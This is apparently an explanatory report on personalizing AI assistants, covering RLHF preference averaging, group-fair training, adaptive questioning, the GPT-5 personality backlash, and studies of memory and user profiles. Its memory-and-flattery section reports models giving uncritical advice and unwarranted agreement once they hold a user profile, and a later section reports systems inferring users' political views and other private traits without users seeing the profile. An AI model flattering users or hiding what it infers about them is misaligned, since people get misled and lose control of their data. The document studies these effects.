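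In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, 20 of whom preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones, and generated 971 comparisons. They trained one reward model on all the comparisons and a separate one for each of three groups that an algorithm had found in the data. The separate models predicted choices more accurately in every group, by 7.3 points for the group the researchers call the majority and by 27.6 and 32.8 points for the other two.

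These figures fit Gârbacea's claim but support it only weakly. The pooled model was right only 46.9 percent of the time, worse than tossing a coin, so almost any alternative would have looked good. The researchers programmed three equally large sets of raters, so it is unclear in what sense one group was a majority. They tested on a quarter of the raters, or about 240 comparisons. If those were divided evenly, each group had about 80, so a gain of 7 points could easily be chance. They also trained only reward models, so nobody received an answer from a finished assistant.

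Personalization can leave some of the majority worse off, depending largely on how well the assistant recognizes people. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are beginners and 100 are bookkeepers, and each explanation helps only its intended readers. Giving everyone the beginner's explanation helps 900 people. An assistant that correctly identifies 95 percent of each group helps 950, but 45 beginners now get an explanation they can't follow. At 85 percent accuracy, 135 beginners lose out and only 85 bookkeepers gain, so the total falls to 850. In this example, personalization helps more people overall only if its accuracy exceeds 90 percent, the majority's share of the users, and some beginners still lose out unless it is 100 percent accurate.

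### Protecting the worst-served group

When an assistant can't tell its users apart and gives them all the same answer, a developer can still change which users that answer favors. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024, called MaxMin-RLHF. It estimates a reward model for each group of raters, then trains one assistant to raise the score of the group with the lowest score. Park and colleagues describe the method as an application of the egalitarian principle in social choice theory.

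In the earlier mortgage example, the simple explanation is worth 1 to beginners, who make up nine in ten users, and nothing to bookkeepers. The fuller explanation is worth 0.8 to everyone, and this rule favors it. Each beginner loses 0.2, each bookkeeper gains 0.8, and the average falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Many people would accept that trade. But the rule would also favor the fuller explanation if it were worth only 0.1 to everyone, and the average would then fall to 0.1.

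The rule also depends on how the developer defines and measures the groups. If the raters in one group choose almost at random, no answer will raise their measured satisfaction much, and training may keep lowering everyone else's in an attempt to raise theirs. Comparing groups at all requires assuming that one point of reward means the same to a beginner as to a bookkeeper.

### Answers that show several views

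A single answer can also address several kinds of reader. If a couple asks whether to fix their mortgage rate, an assistant can recommend the fixed rate if a rise of two percentage points would strain their budget, and the variable rate if they expect to move soon and the fixed one has a penalty for early repayment. Each reader can then find a recommendation, which a bland list of merits wouldn't provide.

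A response can probably often include more than one view, since most prompts in Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study had several widely accepted answers. The main drawback is length. Someone who wanted 50 words gets 150, and someone who wanted a decision still has to make it. On factual questions with one right answer, adding another view just to please more people would mislead them.

### Asking the user first

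An assistant can ask users what they want instead of guessing. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of asking, using simulated users who each cared about two to four features of an answer, such as analogies or formal definitions. The users answered questions but did not volunteer information. Each questioning system could ask five questions before GPT-4.1 wrote the answer. On the paper's scale, 0 is an answer written with no information about the user, and 100 is one written with the user's full list of preferences.

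| System | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model told to ask useful questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Same model trained by reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| No questions, average preferences assumed | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE, the researchers' method | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Reinforcement learning, intended to train a personal assistant, taught the model to ask everyone much the same questions. In one medical task, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. In each conversation, the user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference. The model received a single reward, after the final answer, so training had no direct way to identify which questions had helped. A fixed list that worked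 tolerably well on average was easier to find than a strategy that adapted to each reply.

CAPE avoids this by first learning from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks whichever question should reduce its uncertainty most. For example, it next asks about formal definitions if a user rejects a conversational tone, or about humor if the user likes that tone.

In the same table, assuming average preferences without asking anything beat the model trained by reinforcement learning on three of the four test sets, and CAPE's five questions added only 4 to 6 points. The averages were specific to each task, so they were better informed than a general picture of a typical user. Still, a developer might reasonably ask whether a few points are worth five questions, especially since real people would answer less consistently than simulated ones. Asking badly can also make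 answers worse. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 29 percent of leading models' attempts to find out what a user wanted led to answers that fit the user less well than a generic reply.

### The GPT-5 backlash and selectable personalities

Settings let people state their preferences directly. OpenAI relied on them more after August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. GPT-5 came with four optional personalities, which TechRound lists as Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd.

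Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some people had lost a way of working, and others missed GPT-4o's personality. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user said the model's warmth had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to the same model in April.

OpenAI relented within a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Altman later promised a warmer GPT-5 that would not be as annoying "to most users" as GPT-4o. He added that the company needed "more per-user customization of model personality" (quoted in 9to5Mac). OpenAI then added base styles, such as Friendly, and controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji.

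When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on February 13, it said these controls were now in place and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the old model each day. That would be about 700,000 people, based on the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time of the first backlash. The percentage also understates demand if free users could not choose GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a second backlash, partly over the newer model's comparatively cold personality.

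The episode shows that a new default can upset many people even if its developer considers it better. It is weaker evidence that people want different personalities, because they were also reacting to a sudden loss. Platformer points out that users of any very large product tend to hate change. A developer could separate differences in preference from reactions to loss by offering both models to new users, who were attached to neither.

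Personality menus also help only the people who use them, so a developer that offers many styles must still decide how its model responds to users who haven't chosen one. Most people appear to keep the default, although the 0.1 percent figure is for choosing a model, not a style. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe repeated changes to the default in 2026: a more conversational style in January, a more measured tone in February, fewer caveats in early March, and fewer long or bullet-heavy answers in May.

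### Memory and flattery

Custom instructions are a note that the user writes once and the product adds to every conversation. With memory, the product writes the note itself from past conversations. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Dreaming, a version of memory OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in June 2026, also updates its memories as time passes. With either method, a midwife doesn't have to mention her job each time, and the model doesn't need to be retrained.

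Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether such notes make assistants more agreeable. Over two weeks, 38 American students each asked a chatbot about 90 of their ordinary questions. The researchers then gave five models Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. With the posts, the models received either no information about a student, the student's conversations, or a memory profile drawn from those conversations. The researchers counted how often the advice failed to suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

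| Model | Uncritical advice with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For the top three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalize. Unrelated synthetic conversations also made some models less critical, so not all of the effect came from knowledge of the user.

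Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger test that counted only unwarranted agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages for fictional people, each containing a false, contested or unverifiable claim, and sent them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the person directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the claim. The profile's effect fell to 3.9 points when a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message.

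The near-zero result for Claude 4.6 Opus and the lack of a significant change for GPT-5.1 suggest that memory does not have to make a model more flattering. How a system stores and uses information also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a memory system called Zep produced sycophantic answers to moral questions 24.8 percent of the time when the assistant had earlier supported the user's mistake, but 15.7 percent of the time when the assistant had criticized it. Remembering the assistant's objections along with the user's opinions may therefore reduce sycophancy.

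Training an assistant to center the user carries a similar risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for 20 appealing values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The instructions for "user-centricity" rewarded answers that treated the user "as the authority on their own situation". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions and another on a version that favored the opposite value. Models trained toward the appealing values agreed inappropriately 3 points more often on average than those trained toward the opposites, and the gap for supportiveness was 6 points. Randomly selected values had mixed effects, so the problem lies in how developers define a value rather than in having values.

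### Beliefs, private traits and stereotypes

A personalized model can reinforce a user's beliefs without openly agreeing with them, and it may do so more as its picture of the user's views becomes more accurate. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain one policy on each of ten political topics, with and without a student's conversation history. On average, the history did not make the explanations significantly closer to the student's views. But when a model had a very accurate picture of those views, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to them on a four-point scale than when it had none.

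Models formed such pictures of users from ordinary use. GPT-4.1 Mini described the political views of 71 percent of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 percent. Gârbacea warns that systems can similarly infer health, finances or sexual orientation from harmless-looking preferences, and proposes that users be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned. Current products do not fully allow this. Caswell (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that ChatGPT's profile includes things the user never typed, and that OpenAI admits users can't see all of it.

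A profile can also be wrong. CAPE predicts a user's unstated preferences from their stated ones, which is efficient when the correlations are strong but is also how stereotyping works. If most people who dislike jargon also want short answers, a patient who dislikes jargon but wants every detail will get too little. Wang and colleagues note that people who are on the boundary between groups, or whose needs change, may be badly served. If users can't correct the system, someone who has learned the basics could keep getting explanations meant for beginners.

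Gârbacea also worries that an assistant that fits people's current values too closely will give them no reason to revise those values, and that public debate will suffer if everyone gets a different account of events. Pooled models can also shift people's views. Gârbacea cites research in which heavy use of language models was followed by a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Developers have to watch for both effects, because an assistant could reinforce people's existing views or push them toward taking no side.

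### Telling improvement from mere variation

A personalized assistant gives different people different answers, but those differences may not help them. To check whether they do, a developer can start by reporting satisfaction separately for groups such as beginners and experts, speakers of different dialects, and people with short and long histories with the assistant. The average for the worst-served group shows whether gains in other groups have hidden a failure in the overall average.

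Chance can also create gaps in satisfaction between groups. If a survey covers ten groups of 100 users, and every user has a 75 percent chance of being satisfied, the best and worst groups will typically differ by about 13 percentage points. A developer should therefore repeat the survey and check whether the same group comes last.

Having each user rate both a default answer and a personalized one, unlabeled and in random order, keeps differences in how strictly people rate from affecting the comparison. Jain and colleagues used this design for their political explanations, asking students to rate how close each version was to their own views rather than how satisfied they were with it. Students gave the two versions different ratings 48 percent of the time, but the average rating hardly changed. This shows how a system can change many answers without moving them in any consistent direction.

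A useful third option is an answer personalized for somebody else. If users like it as much as the one personalized for them, the system has probably found a generally better style, which the developer could give to everyone without keeping profiles. The test should include questions the user is mistaken about, with the answers scored for accuracy, because people may prefer the version that agrees with them. Some users should also judge the answers again weeks later, when they know whether the advice worked.

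Developers also need a comparison to judge variety. Davey and colleagues found that one model's repeated answers resemble one another more than different people's answers do. A personalized assistant that narrowed that gap would be closer to human variety, but random changes of tone could narrow it too. The developer can check by generating several answers for the same user. If those differ from one another as much as answers for different users do, the added variety is unrelated to who is asking.
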